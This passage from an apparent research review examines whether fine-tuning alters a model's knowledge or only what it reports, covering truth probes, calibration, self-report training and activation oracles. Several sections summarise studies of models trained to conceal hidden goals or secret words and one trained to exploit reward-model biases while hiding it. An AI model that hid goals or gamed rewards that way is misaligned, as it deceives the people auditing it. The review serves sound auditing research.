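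The correction is probably too small. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions with four options each, and guesses at the other 400. It gets 100 of those right and scores 70%. An assistant with the same knowledge guesses at the same 400 questions, so it gets 75 of the 100 lucky answers wrong and 75 of the earlier misses right. The apparent loss is 7.5%, but the formula corrects for only $0.1 \times 0.3 = 3\%$, so the remaining 4.5% would be mistaken for forgetting. The formula's estimate is too low because it applies the assistant's overall error rate to the lucky guesses, when the assistant makes errors much more often on questions it doesn't know.

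Real models don't guess completely at random, so the leftover may be smaller than this. The comparison for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, gives an idea of how large the leftover is. The model lost 1.3% and gained 1.4% after further reinforcement learning that Harmon and colleagues suspect barely changed it. Most of the losses in the table are several times larger, so luck is unlikely to explain them all, though weaker models guess more often and should show more accidental changes.

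### Lost facts or unsuitable prompts?

The losses varied by subject. The Llama assistant lost 25.3% in "culture" and 20.6% in "knowledge", while in mathematics it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%. The culture category has just two tasks, on sports and film recommendations, and the knowledge category includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, so the results for school and university subjects are better evidence about stored facts. In the humanities and social sciences, the assistant lost 7.6% and gained 9.8%, and in science and technology it lost 5.9% and gained 15.1%.

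The base models and assistants also received different prompts. Harmon and colleagues gave the base models worked examples to teach them the answer format, and gave the assistants instructions, in a chat format where one was available. This was a reasonable way to help each model do its best, but it means the models differed in their prompts as well as their weights. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, the base models answered directly, whereas the assistants reasoned first. Some of the assistants' gains may therefore come from that reasoning.

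Another test shows how much the prompt can matter. When the researchers gave chat-style prompts to Qwen models that had received extra pretraining on code, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, but many put their answers inside code, where the marking program had trouble finding them. The apparent forgetting was much smaller when the prompt included worked examples. Similarly, a mathematics assistant, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, lost 21.4%, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced stray text in several languages.

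Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they measure as forgetting may be a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, and that gains often reflect better elicitation. The counts establish that assistant training changes many individual answers, but not how many of those changes are changes in knowledge.

### Where the models keep facts

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for changes inside models by comparing each base model with its finished assistant and with a version that received only supervised fine-tuning. It mainly covers the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

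To find where a model uses a fact, the researchers gave it a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one with a different city, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They recorded the model's internal state at every layer and word position. They then reran the false statement, replacing the state at one position in one layer with the matching state from the true statement. If this pushed the model towards answering "TRUE", that state must have carried information relevant to the fact. They repeated the test for every position and layer to map where the model used the fact.

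The maps of the base Llama and its assistant were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on seven sets of statements. The method makes high correlations more likely because it averages over many statements and sets every effect in the lower half of the range to zero. Even so, both models relied mostly on the city, the country and the end of the prompt.

The researchers also moved internal states between models. States from the base model almost always worked in the assistant, but states from the assistant often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that assistant training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones. The new ones may represent the same facts in a form that the base model can't use, rather than new facts.

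### Does a truth probe still work after assistant training?

Du and colleagues then tested whether the two models distinguish truth from falsehood in the same way. They built probes from the difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements, the same basic method Wang and colleagues used to examine implanted beliefs. The table shows how accurately two probes, one trained on the assistant and one on the base model, classified statements from the Llama assistant's activations. For each subject, the researchers trained both probes only on the other five.

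| Subject | Probe from the assistant | Probe from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe worked about as well as the assistant's own. Adding the probe's direction to the assistant's activations, or subtracting it, also switched answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as the assistant's own direction did.

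The same kind of experiment can detect a change between the models, since it did find one in how they refuse harmful requests. The Llama assistant refused 98% of a set of such requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction reduced it only to 95%.

A direct translator that has to keep up with a changing predictor is at a disadvantage if fine-tuning rearranges the features it reads. In these models, assistant training barely moved the main truth feature, so a developer could have trained this simple reporter on the base model and used it on the assistant without adjustment.

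A truth direction can stay stable while the statements marked as true along it change. If assistant training replaced Canberra with Sydney as Australia's capital, the model could store the new answer in the same place as the old one and mark it as true along the same direction. The probe would then accurately detect a false belief. Du and colleagues tested simple, unambiguous statements, which the probes usually classified correctly both before and after training. Their results are therefore good evidence that widely known facts survive training, but little evidence about rare ones.

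### Confidence before and after training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Assistant training often changes a model's calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for the finding that this training can make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. The earlier evidence came mostly from multiple-choice questions, where a single token gives the whole answer.

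In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to answers in ordinary language. They asked a model the same question repeatedly and grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but assistants weren't reliably well calibrated in any style of answer.

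The researchers explain the base models' calibration by the loss used in pretraining. Suppose a model gives one of two possible answers with 70% confidence on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696\ \text{nats},$$

which would fall to about 0.673 if it lowered its confidence to 60%. Pretraining therefore rewards the correction, provided the model can learn to make it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that being calibrated is equivalent to having no adjustment of this kind left that would reduce the loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

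Reinforcement learning has a different incentive. If a model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it does best by always giving the answer that is right 60% of the time, which makes it look 100% confident. Developers usually hold it back with a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. Because of this penalty, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes such training as redistributing probability among outputs the base model could already produce. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$, $r(y)$ its expected reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off is

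$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4, and $\beta = 0.1$. Fine-tuning then raises the odds of the better answer from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^2 \approx 11$, so the model's apparent confidence rises from 60% to about 92%. Its underlying estimate needn't have changed, and anyone who knew the rule could recover the original 60% from the 92%. In this idealised case, the loss of calibration is purely a change in what the model reports.

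Real assistants may be more complicated, but some of the evidence supports the same conclusion. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. They attribute this to the model being unable to predict which answer it will reach until it has done the reasoning. Asking for reasoning doesn't change the weights or the knowledge stored in them, so poor calibration doesn't by itself show that stored knowledge has changed.

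The chat format affects confidence too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes a 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. The weights and the answer are the same in both cases, so the difference in confidence comes from how the answer is presented.

It remains unclear what changes inside the model. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which adjust how confident a model is without changing which token it ranks first. The base models and assistants had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these don't explain the difference in confidence. A more direct test would be to train a probe to predict, from the assistant's activations, how likely its answer is to be right. If the probe were as well calibrated as the base model,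 the assistant would still have the information and only express it differently, though a poorly calibrated probe would be less conclusive.

### Causes that released models can't separate

Comparing a base model with its assistant version shows the combined effect of all the training in between, which can include supervised fine-tuning, several kinds of feedback training and further training on specialist text. Developers seldom publish all the training data. If the assistant gets a question wrong that its base model got right, the data may have contradicted the fact, taught something similar that interfered with it, or never covered the subject. A newly correct answer may mean that the training taught the fact or made it easier to recall. These comparisons also can't show what training aimed at self-report would do, because accurately reporting what the model knows is at most one of many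 aims of assistant training.

Du and colleagues studied intermediate, supervised versions trained on Tulu, a published collection of instructions and responses. They extracted 55 pairs of true and false statements from facts in Tulu, and the maps for the base Llama and its supervised version still had a correlation of 0.997. At least for these facts, the agreement isn't simply due to their absence from the training data.

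Prompts are harder to equalise because a list of examples may handicap an assistant and an instruction may handicap a base model. Using the best prompt for each introduces another difference into the comparison. Testing several wordings can reveal part of the problem. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version and found that the chat model's answers depended more on how the question was worded. A single wording could therefore make an assistant seem to have lost facts that it would give if asked another way.

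A recovery test like the one Zheng and colleagues used would help more, because it could identify spurious forgetting. Researchers could apply it to the questions that the base model answered correctly and the assistant didn't. The studies by Wu, Harmon, Du and their colleagues didn't include one.

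## Experiments that train a model to report its own beliefs or behaviour

Some researchers have fine-tuned models specifically to report what they believe or how they behave. Since the fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the beliefs and behaviour, it comes close to training a reporter inside the predictor. A report can therefore describe the model accurately as it was before the fine-tuning but not as it is now.

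### Learning from a weaker model's labels

OpenAI researchers tested early on whether fine-tuning can draw out knowledge that the labellers themselves lack. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for fallible human labellers. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger base model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, and called the result the ceiling. They scored the large model trained on weak labels by the share of the gap it closed:

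$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% with an extra loss term that encouraged confident predictions. It recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

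In an appendix, Burns and colleagues froze the large model and trained only a new linear head on the weak labels, which amounts to training a probe. The trends were similar to those from fine-tuning the whole model, but fine-tuning worked better.

Fine-tuning may have gained that advantage by using knowledge that a linear head couldn't read, or by changing what the model knew. Comparison with the ceiling doesn't show which happened. Burns and colleagues treat the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows", but training on correct labels can teach a model things as well as elicit them. All the scores compare final answers with correct labels, so they can't show whether a wrong answer reflects a belief that the weak labels altered. The experiment may also be easier than the real problem. The researchers point out that their large models may not have learned features for imitating a small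 model's errors, whereas a superhuman model would probably represent human behaviour very well.

### Training a model to admit its mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to report whether its own answers were true. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer from the model and once with a false one. After each answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. The researchers trained the model on both its answers and its replies about them, so it learned to give false answers some of the time and to admit they were false.

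The honesty carried over to very different situations. In one test, the model acted as a tutor with instructions to get the user's email address and keep this goal confidential. When asked the main test question, the original model always denied having a hidden goal, while the fine-tuned model admitted it so reliably that its answers distinguished conversations with and without hidden goals almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1).

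In one check, Li and colleagues asked several versions of the model 400 new questions, then separately gave it right and wrong answers to judge. This check is relevant to whether the model's knowledge changed, though they didn't set out to test that and leave changes in weights and activations to future work.

| What the model trained on | Own answers correct | Supplied answers judged correctly |
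|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 99% | 98% |
| False answers and admissions | 61% | 96% |
| False answers only | 66% | 73% |
| Admissions only | 95% | 96% |

The version trained on both parts gave far more wrong answers than the original, but it could still tell right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that the training changed what the model reported rather than what it knew. Judged by its answers alone, the model would have seemed to have lost more than a third of its knowledge.

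The check is limited because recognising a correct answer is easier than recalling it, and because the test questions were new and so provide little evidence about the particular facts the model had practised getting wrong. The version trained only on false answers is harder to classify, since its judging score of 73% could mean either that its knowledge was damaged or that a habit of answering unreliably had spread to its judgements. Retraining it on honest judgements about other questions might have distinguished these explanations.

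The researchers also found no significant change in scores on three hard tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge. This makes broad damage to the model unlikely, but it could still have lost individual facts.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues chose questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version to call its usual answer false and the correct answer true. They trained another to do the reverse, which contradicted the facts but matched what the model apparently believed. The first version mostly failed to become more honest about hidden goals, while the second kept much of the improvement.

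When a developer trains a model to report its beliefs, using accurate labels to correct its mistakes either teaches it to say something it doesn't believe or changes the belief. The experiment suggests that honesty training works better when the labels match the model's beliefs, but developers can identify those beliefs only where they already have some way to elicit them.

Using a separate, fine-tuned copy to do the reporting leaves the acting model's knowledge unchanged. Li and colleagues gave the fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 transcripts of the original model's work and questioned it about them. It still did far better than the model without fine-tuning, although it revealed fewer details and often mistook decoy goals planted in the instructions for real ones. But the goals it reported were written in the text it was given, and it would have no such text to consult about a belief stored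 only in the original's weights.

After fine-tuning, the model carried out its hidden tasks about as often as before, but when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. It may therefore disclose its hidden tasks more often partly because it is more likely to ignore instructions to conceal them. The researchers think this contributed but wasn't the main cause.

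### Predicting behaviour that the training changes

A model's behaviour is easier to remeasure after training than its beliefs, and Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made use of this in *Strangers to Themselves*. They first recorded how twelve released models behaved in nine evaluations. In one, they counted how often a model dropped a correct exam answer in each subject when the user disagreed. They then asked each model to predict its own rates.

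Before any training, a model's predictions of its own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what it did. Showing the model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave a slightly higher correlation of 0.28. The average behaviour of the other models had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's behaviour. The models' accounts of themselves therefore contained very little that was specific to them.

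The researchers next used low-rank adapters to train four models to predict their own answers more accurately. Each training prompt showed a few yes-or-no questions on a theme and asked how many out of 100 similar questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the model's measured rate of "yes" answers per 100, such as 83.

They scored the results using a quirk that differs a lot between models. A model may endorse a statement 80% of the time when endorsing it means saying "yes", but only 55% of the time when it means saying "no". The difference, here 0.25, is the model's acquiescence gap. They measured this gap for 40 categories of question that were absent from training and correlated it with the model's predictions.

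| Model | Drift | Own gap, before training | Own gap, after training | Old gap, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.719 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.949 | 0.942 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.949 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.934 | 0.736 |

Drift is how much training changed the gap itself. The next two columns show how well each model predicted its own behaviour at the time. The last column compares the trained model's predictions with its behaviour before training, which the training labels recorded.

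Training made every model better at predicting its own behaviour, but it also changed that behaviour. This creates what Blandfort and Pawar call a fixed-point problem. Suppose a model says "yes" to 60 of 100 questions and learns to report "60", but the training also makes it agree more often, so that it now says "yes" to 80. Its report matches its old behaviour but is 20 too low for its current behaviour. Retraining it to report "80" could change its behaviour again.

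A score against a model's old behaviour becomes a worse measure of self-knowledge as the behaviour drifts, and it can be too high or too low. Across the four models, the difference between the scores against old and new behaviour grows with drift, from 0.006 for DeepSeek to 0.198 for Llama. The researchers conclude that the score against old behaviour overstates self-knowledge, and that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be. Their figures support the first conclusion for Qwen, which scored 0.949 against its old behaviour and 0.851 against its new behaviour. For Llama they show the opposite, since it predicted its new behaviour much better than its old.

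Llama's result also shows a limit of re-measuring. A model can become accurate about itself by learning how it behaves, or by coming to behave as it says, much as the toy network's prediction and answer moved towards the same mistake. The high score is consistent with both, and only the drift figure signals a possible problem. Correlation would also miss a shift of the same amount in every gap.

### A control that never consults the model

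Fine-tuning can also make a model behave more like other models. A generic description of AI assistants will then fit it better, and its self-reports will look more accurate even if it has learned nothing about itself.

Blandfort and Pawar checked for this with a predictor that uses only the average behaviour of the other models. They applied it to an evaluation, not used in training, of how a model's decisions about people vary with demographic group. The table shows how much each correlation rose after fine-tuning.

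| Model | Self-report | Average of other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
| Llama | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |
| DeepSeek | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |

More than half of Llama's apparent gain came from its behaviour becoming easier to predict. The Gemma result is the most convincing. DeepSeek's self-report hardly improved, and the difference is positive mainly because the control got worse. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers exclude Llama and Qwen from this evaluation because their behaviour was too noisy to score. They also found no consistent gains on two other evaluations, so whatever the models learned about themselves was narrow.

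In earlier work, Binder and colleagues introduced a different kind of training, in which a model learns to predict features of its reply to a single prompt, such as its second word. This training raised Llama's accuracy on new categories from 45.8% to 73.6%. Yet Llama became no better at predicting its general tendencies (0.18 before and 0.19 after), and its apparent gain on the demographic evaluation disappeared when the researchers applied the control.

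Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation, which they label as interpretation. While a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about its reply, so training only has to connect that information to the report. But a single pass through the network doesn't represent the model's rate of agreement across thousands of questions, so training can only make the model memorise which number goes with which kind of question. If they are right, the first kind of training gives the model a way to report information it already has, while the second teaches it new facts, which can disturb old ones.

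All of this concerns behaviour, and a model that agrees with users more often after training may still have the same beliefs as before. To find out whether its beliefs have changed, researchers have to measure them separately from its answers.

### Better beliefs or better use of them?

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, using a task in which the ideal belief can be calculated exactly. A user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds, and the model has to work out what the user cares about and recommend the right flight. Each flight has a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a fixed weight between −1 and 1, and a flight's value is the weighted sum of its features.

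Call the weights $\theta$, the flights on offer in round $i$ $O_i$, the user's choice $c_i$, and everything seen up to that round $D_i$. An ideal assistant updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule,

$$P(\theta\mid D_i)\;\propto\;P(c_i\mid O_i,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid D_{i-1}),$$

and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. If the user picks a slow, cheap flight over a fast, expensive one, the assistant becomes more confident that they care about price.

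The researchers compared two models fine-tuned from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, one trained to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other trained on the user's true choices. The ideal assistant's recommendations include more wrong answers, since they match the user's true choice only 81% of the time in the last round. But they always follow from the evidence so far, whereas the true choice often depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet.

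Neither model trained on statements about its beliefs, so this isn't self-report training. The study is still useful here because it separates a model's answer from the belief behind it. The researchers trained probes to read the ideal assistant's beliefs from each model's activations, and measured the error as a divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. For the beliefs held before the last round, the error was 0.25 in the imitator and 0.40 in the model trained on true choices. In the original Gemma, the probes did no better than treating every weight as equally likely.

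They then applied the ideal assistant's exact rule for choosing a flight to the decoded beliefs. The rule makes no errors of its own, so any remaining mistakes must come from the beliefs or from the probe that read them. To test whether the models use their beliefs, the researchers also averaged activations from conversations in which the ideal assistant was most confident about, say, a preference for low prices, and blended the average into a model's activations during a new conversation. If the model uses its beliefs, its recommendation should change whenever the ideal assistant's would, and otherwise stay the same. Because the two models share an origin, the researchers could also copy beliefs from one into the other.

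| Test | Imitator of the ideal assistant | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Own recommendations | 84% | 69% |
| Exact rule applied to decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |
| Injected beliefs from the same model | 77% | 52% |
| Injected beliefs from the other model | 61% | 61% |

The first two rows show agreement with the ideal assistant. The last two give equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it shouldn't, so chance is about 50%.

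The first two rows show how much of the 15-point difference between the models comes from better beliefs and how much from better use of them. With the same exact rule applied to both, the imitator is still 8 points ahead because its beliefs are better. The remaining 7 points come from better use, since the imitator falls 2 points short of what its decoded beliefs allow and the other model falls 9 points short. The split is approximate because linear probes may miss some of what a model encodes.

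Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models act on most of what they encode, and that training a model to imitate the ideal assistant also improves its beliefs. The exact rule supports both conclusions. The injections support the second but fit badly with the first. The model trained on true choices scored close to chance when the researchers injected its own beliefs, so it may hardly use them. However, the researchers chose the layers and word positions for the injection to suit the imitating model, and may have missed the places where the other model uses its beliefs.

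The transplants have a similar ambiguity. The imitator did worse with the other model's beliefs, either because those beliefs were poorer or because it couldn't read them as well. The reverse transplant is stronger evidence, since the other model improved from 52% to 61% with the imitator's beliefs. A mismatch between the models would have made that result worse, so the imitator's beliefs must have contained something useful that the other model's lacked.

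In the researchers' control, the probes found almost nothing in the original model, and the researchers attribute what they decoded from the trained models to fine-tuning. Training on recommendations therefore changed what the models infer about a user, which counts as a knowledge change even though it was an improvement. The researchers also say that their results agree with the view that fine-tuning mostly affects how a model expresses what it already encodes, but the control suggests otherwise for this task.

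### How much one stated probability reveals

Few real questions have an ideal belief to compare against, and probes require access to a model's activations. It is easier to ask the model for a probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests how well that probability represents everything else a model says and does about the same question.

They gave nine released models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 separate responses, including probabilities, plain decisions, bets, and decisions with stated costs for mistakes. They assumed that a single hidden degree of belief, $z$, lay behind all of them. The stated probability should equal $z$ on average, and the chance of saying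 "yes" to decision $j$ should rise with $z$:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1\mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ describe how readily the model says "yes" to that decision and how sharply its answer depends on its belief.

To test the stated probability, the researchers inferred $z$ from it alone, predicted each of the other responses, and compared these predictions with ones based on all the remaining responses. They measured accuracy by how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, which is 50% by chance. If all the responses together achieve 90% and the stated probability alone achieves 87%, the stated probability captures $0.37/0.40$, or about 93%, of the predictive performance above chance.

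The share captured by stated probabilities was over 90% for the best models and clearly lower for weaker ones. The weaker models' decisions also shifted with the framing. These models often needed a stronger belief to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms.

These results make stated probabilities a reasonable measure of belief in strong models, as long as nobody has trained the model on them. Smolin and Wilder didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning. If training rewards a model for stating particular probabilities, those probabilities may change while its decisions stay the same, which would suggest that only its reporting has changed. If its decisions change too, the training has affected something that both the stated probabilities and the decisions depend on. Even then, $z$ comes entirely from the model's responses and could miss a belief that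 shows up only in its activations.

Such a comparison would also need many samples, since a single pair of answers could differ only because the model reasoned differently each time. When Smolin and Wilder let two of the models reason before stating a probability, roughly half the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning it followed.

### Which designs can detect a moving target

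When researchers freeze a model and train only a new head to report on it, the model itself doesn't change. If training the reporter also updates the model's weights, the changes researchers can detect depend on what they measure again afterwards.

| Comparison | Detects changed behaviour? | Detects changed knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports scored against labels or records from before training | No | No |
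| Behaviour measured before and after training | Yes | No |
| The model's own answers compared with its judgements of supplied answers, before and after | Yes, in its answers | Partly, for facts it can recognise |
| Stated probabilities compared with decisions, before and after | Yes | Partly, if the decisions depend on the belief |
| Beliefs decoded from activations before and after training | No | Yes, as far as the probe can read them |

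Decoding comes closest to a direct test, but a probe fitted to the original model may give wrong results on the fine-tuned one. Fitting a new probe avoids that problem but may hide the fact that the old one no longer works. Using both would show whether information had disappeared or only changed form. The flight study also had an exact ideal belief for every conversation, which a developer asking about tampered cameras wouldn't have.

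None of these five studies decoded a model's beliefs both before and after training it to report them. Blandfort and Pawar propose part of such an experiment, using a linear probe to predict an open model's rates from its activations. Running the probe before and after self-report training could show whether the training added the information or connected the report to information the model already had.

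## Tests of methods that train the reporter while preserving knowledge

The surest way to stop reporter training from changing a model's knowledge is to freeze the model's weights and train a second model to read its activations. Low-rank adapters and penalties on changed outputs offer less protection, because both allow training to change the model and only try to limit how much.

### A second model that reads the first

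Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tune a language model, the decoder, to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. For example, the target model reads a conversation that includes an instruction to talk like a pirate. The researchers copy the target's activations from one layer into the decoder, ask the decoder about the assistant's tone, and train it on the known answer. This training changes only the decoder's weights, so the target, which is the predictor here, stays fixed. Pan and colleagues also use the decoder to steer the target, and that does change the target's weights.

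Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. Each oracle is a copy of the target with a low-rank adapter. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add one of the target's activations, $v_i$, to the oracle's own internal state, $h_i$, after rescaling it to the same length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

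The oracles trained on about a million examples. In most, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. The rest were questions about instructions or yes-or-no questions about a text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

The researchers tested the oracles on models separately fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, the target models had learned the tastes and home countries of 100 invented people. Given only the activations from "My name is" and a person's name, the oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, up from 5% without oracle training. The oracle for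 Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, so they had never learned these facts.

The open models could answer over 80% of such questions when asked directly. Part of the gap may arise because the prompt never mentions food or sport, and a model may recall someone's favourite food only when a question calls for it. Freezing the predictor preserves everything in its weights, but a decoder can read only what reaches the activations. Karvonen and colleagues add that the models' knowledge seemed brittle, since the models did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes-or-no answer.

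### Whose knowledge is the decoder reporting?

A decoder is a language model with its own knowledge, so it may answer a question correctly without using the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using facts such as a country's currency. A Llama decoder trained with the LatentQA method averaged 64%, the same as an ordinary Llama given the original text and no activations. With a Ministral model, the text-only version scored 68% and the decoder 61%.

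In the next experiment, the two models knew different facts. When only the target had learned about invented people and their invented attributes, the decoder got every question wrong. When only the decoder had learned these facts, it still gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the target's activations couldn't have supplied the facts, so a decoder that faithfully translated those activations would have had no answer to report.

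This is much like the human simulator's failure, except that the decoder replaces the predictor's beliefs with its own rather than with a person's. Freezing the predictor does not prevent this.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested an activation oracle on 54 short passages, such as "No, because it's a", that a model had written both while solving a complete problem and while solving one with information missing. The words were identical, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the 54 passages.

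They also asked oracles about topics that Chinese models tend to censor. An oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more than one that received them. It had started as a copy of the censored model, so it already knew the facts, and its training had apparently made it less likely to withhold them. The oracle's answers therefore came partly from a change in what the copy reported. The workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends always running the oracle without activations as a check.

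Some of the poor scores came from how researchers marked the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen models tend to say "no" to everything. On a test of whether a model was just agreeing with its user, the original oracle's answers were 50% accurate, which is chance, but the probability it gave to "yes" was higher for a true case than for a false one 83% of the time. Better training questions and activations from several layers raised the average score on the paper's benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

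The improved oracles still often make things up. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that recur. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy from 47% to 94% by requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree, but this left four-fifths of the questions unanswered. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) also found that agreement was the best guide to correctness when the oracle writes freely, and that asking it to state its confidence was useless. Requiring agreement filters out guesses, but it wouldn't catch a decoder that answers from its own firm beliefs, since those answers would recur too.

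The choice of starting model also matters. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to hide a word. An oracle built from one of these models very rarely recovered that model's hidden word. A developer auditing a fine-tuned model may therefore do better to build the oracle from the version before fine-tuning, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

### Explanations without labelled answers

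Question-and-answer training needs correct answers, which brings back the limits of human labellers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, avoid most of this need. They make two copies of the target. One copy, AV, turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation $z$. The other, AR, tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. The target stays frozen while both copies train to reduce

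$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h).$$

The researchers first train the copies on text summaries, because otherwise the explanations are nonsense. After this stage, the reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raises that to 60–80%.

They tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed the biases of the models that score answers in reinforcement learning, and further training had taught Haiku to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Automated auditors using the autoencoder could discover that the model knew about the biases, even without access to its training data.

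The explaining copy started from the same fine-tuned Haiku, so it had the Oxford study in its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as training that elicits the model's latent knowledge. An auditor who wants to know what the model has stored can use the copy's answer regardless of where it came from, but the answer is weaker evidence that the target was using that knowledge when it wrote a particular reply.

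The loss rewards explanations for helping to rebuild the activation, not for being true. Throughout training, the explanations made false claims about the text at a substantial and fairly steady rate, although they were more reliable on broad themes than on details. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

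*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that reconstruction scores do little to separate true explanations from partly false ones. A true explanation of an activation scored higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims made false only 56–64% of the time. An explanation could therefore identify the right moment in the SmartVault and still be wrong about the diamond.

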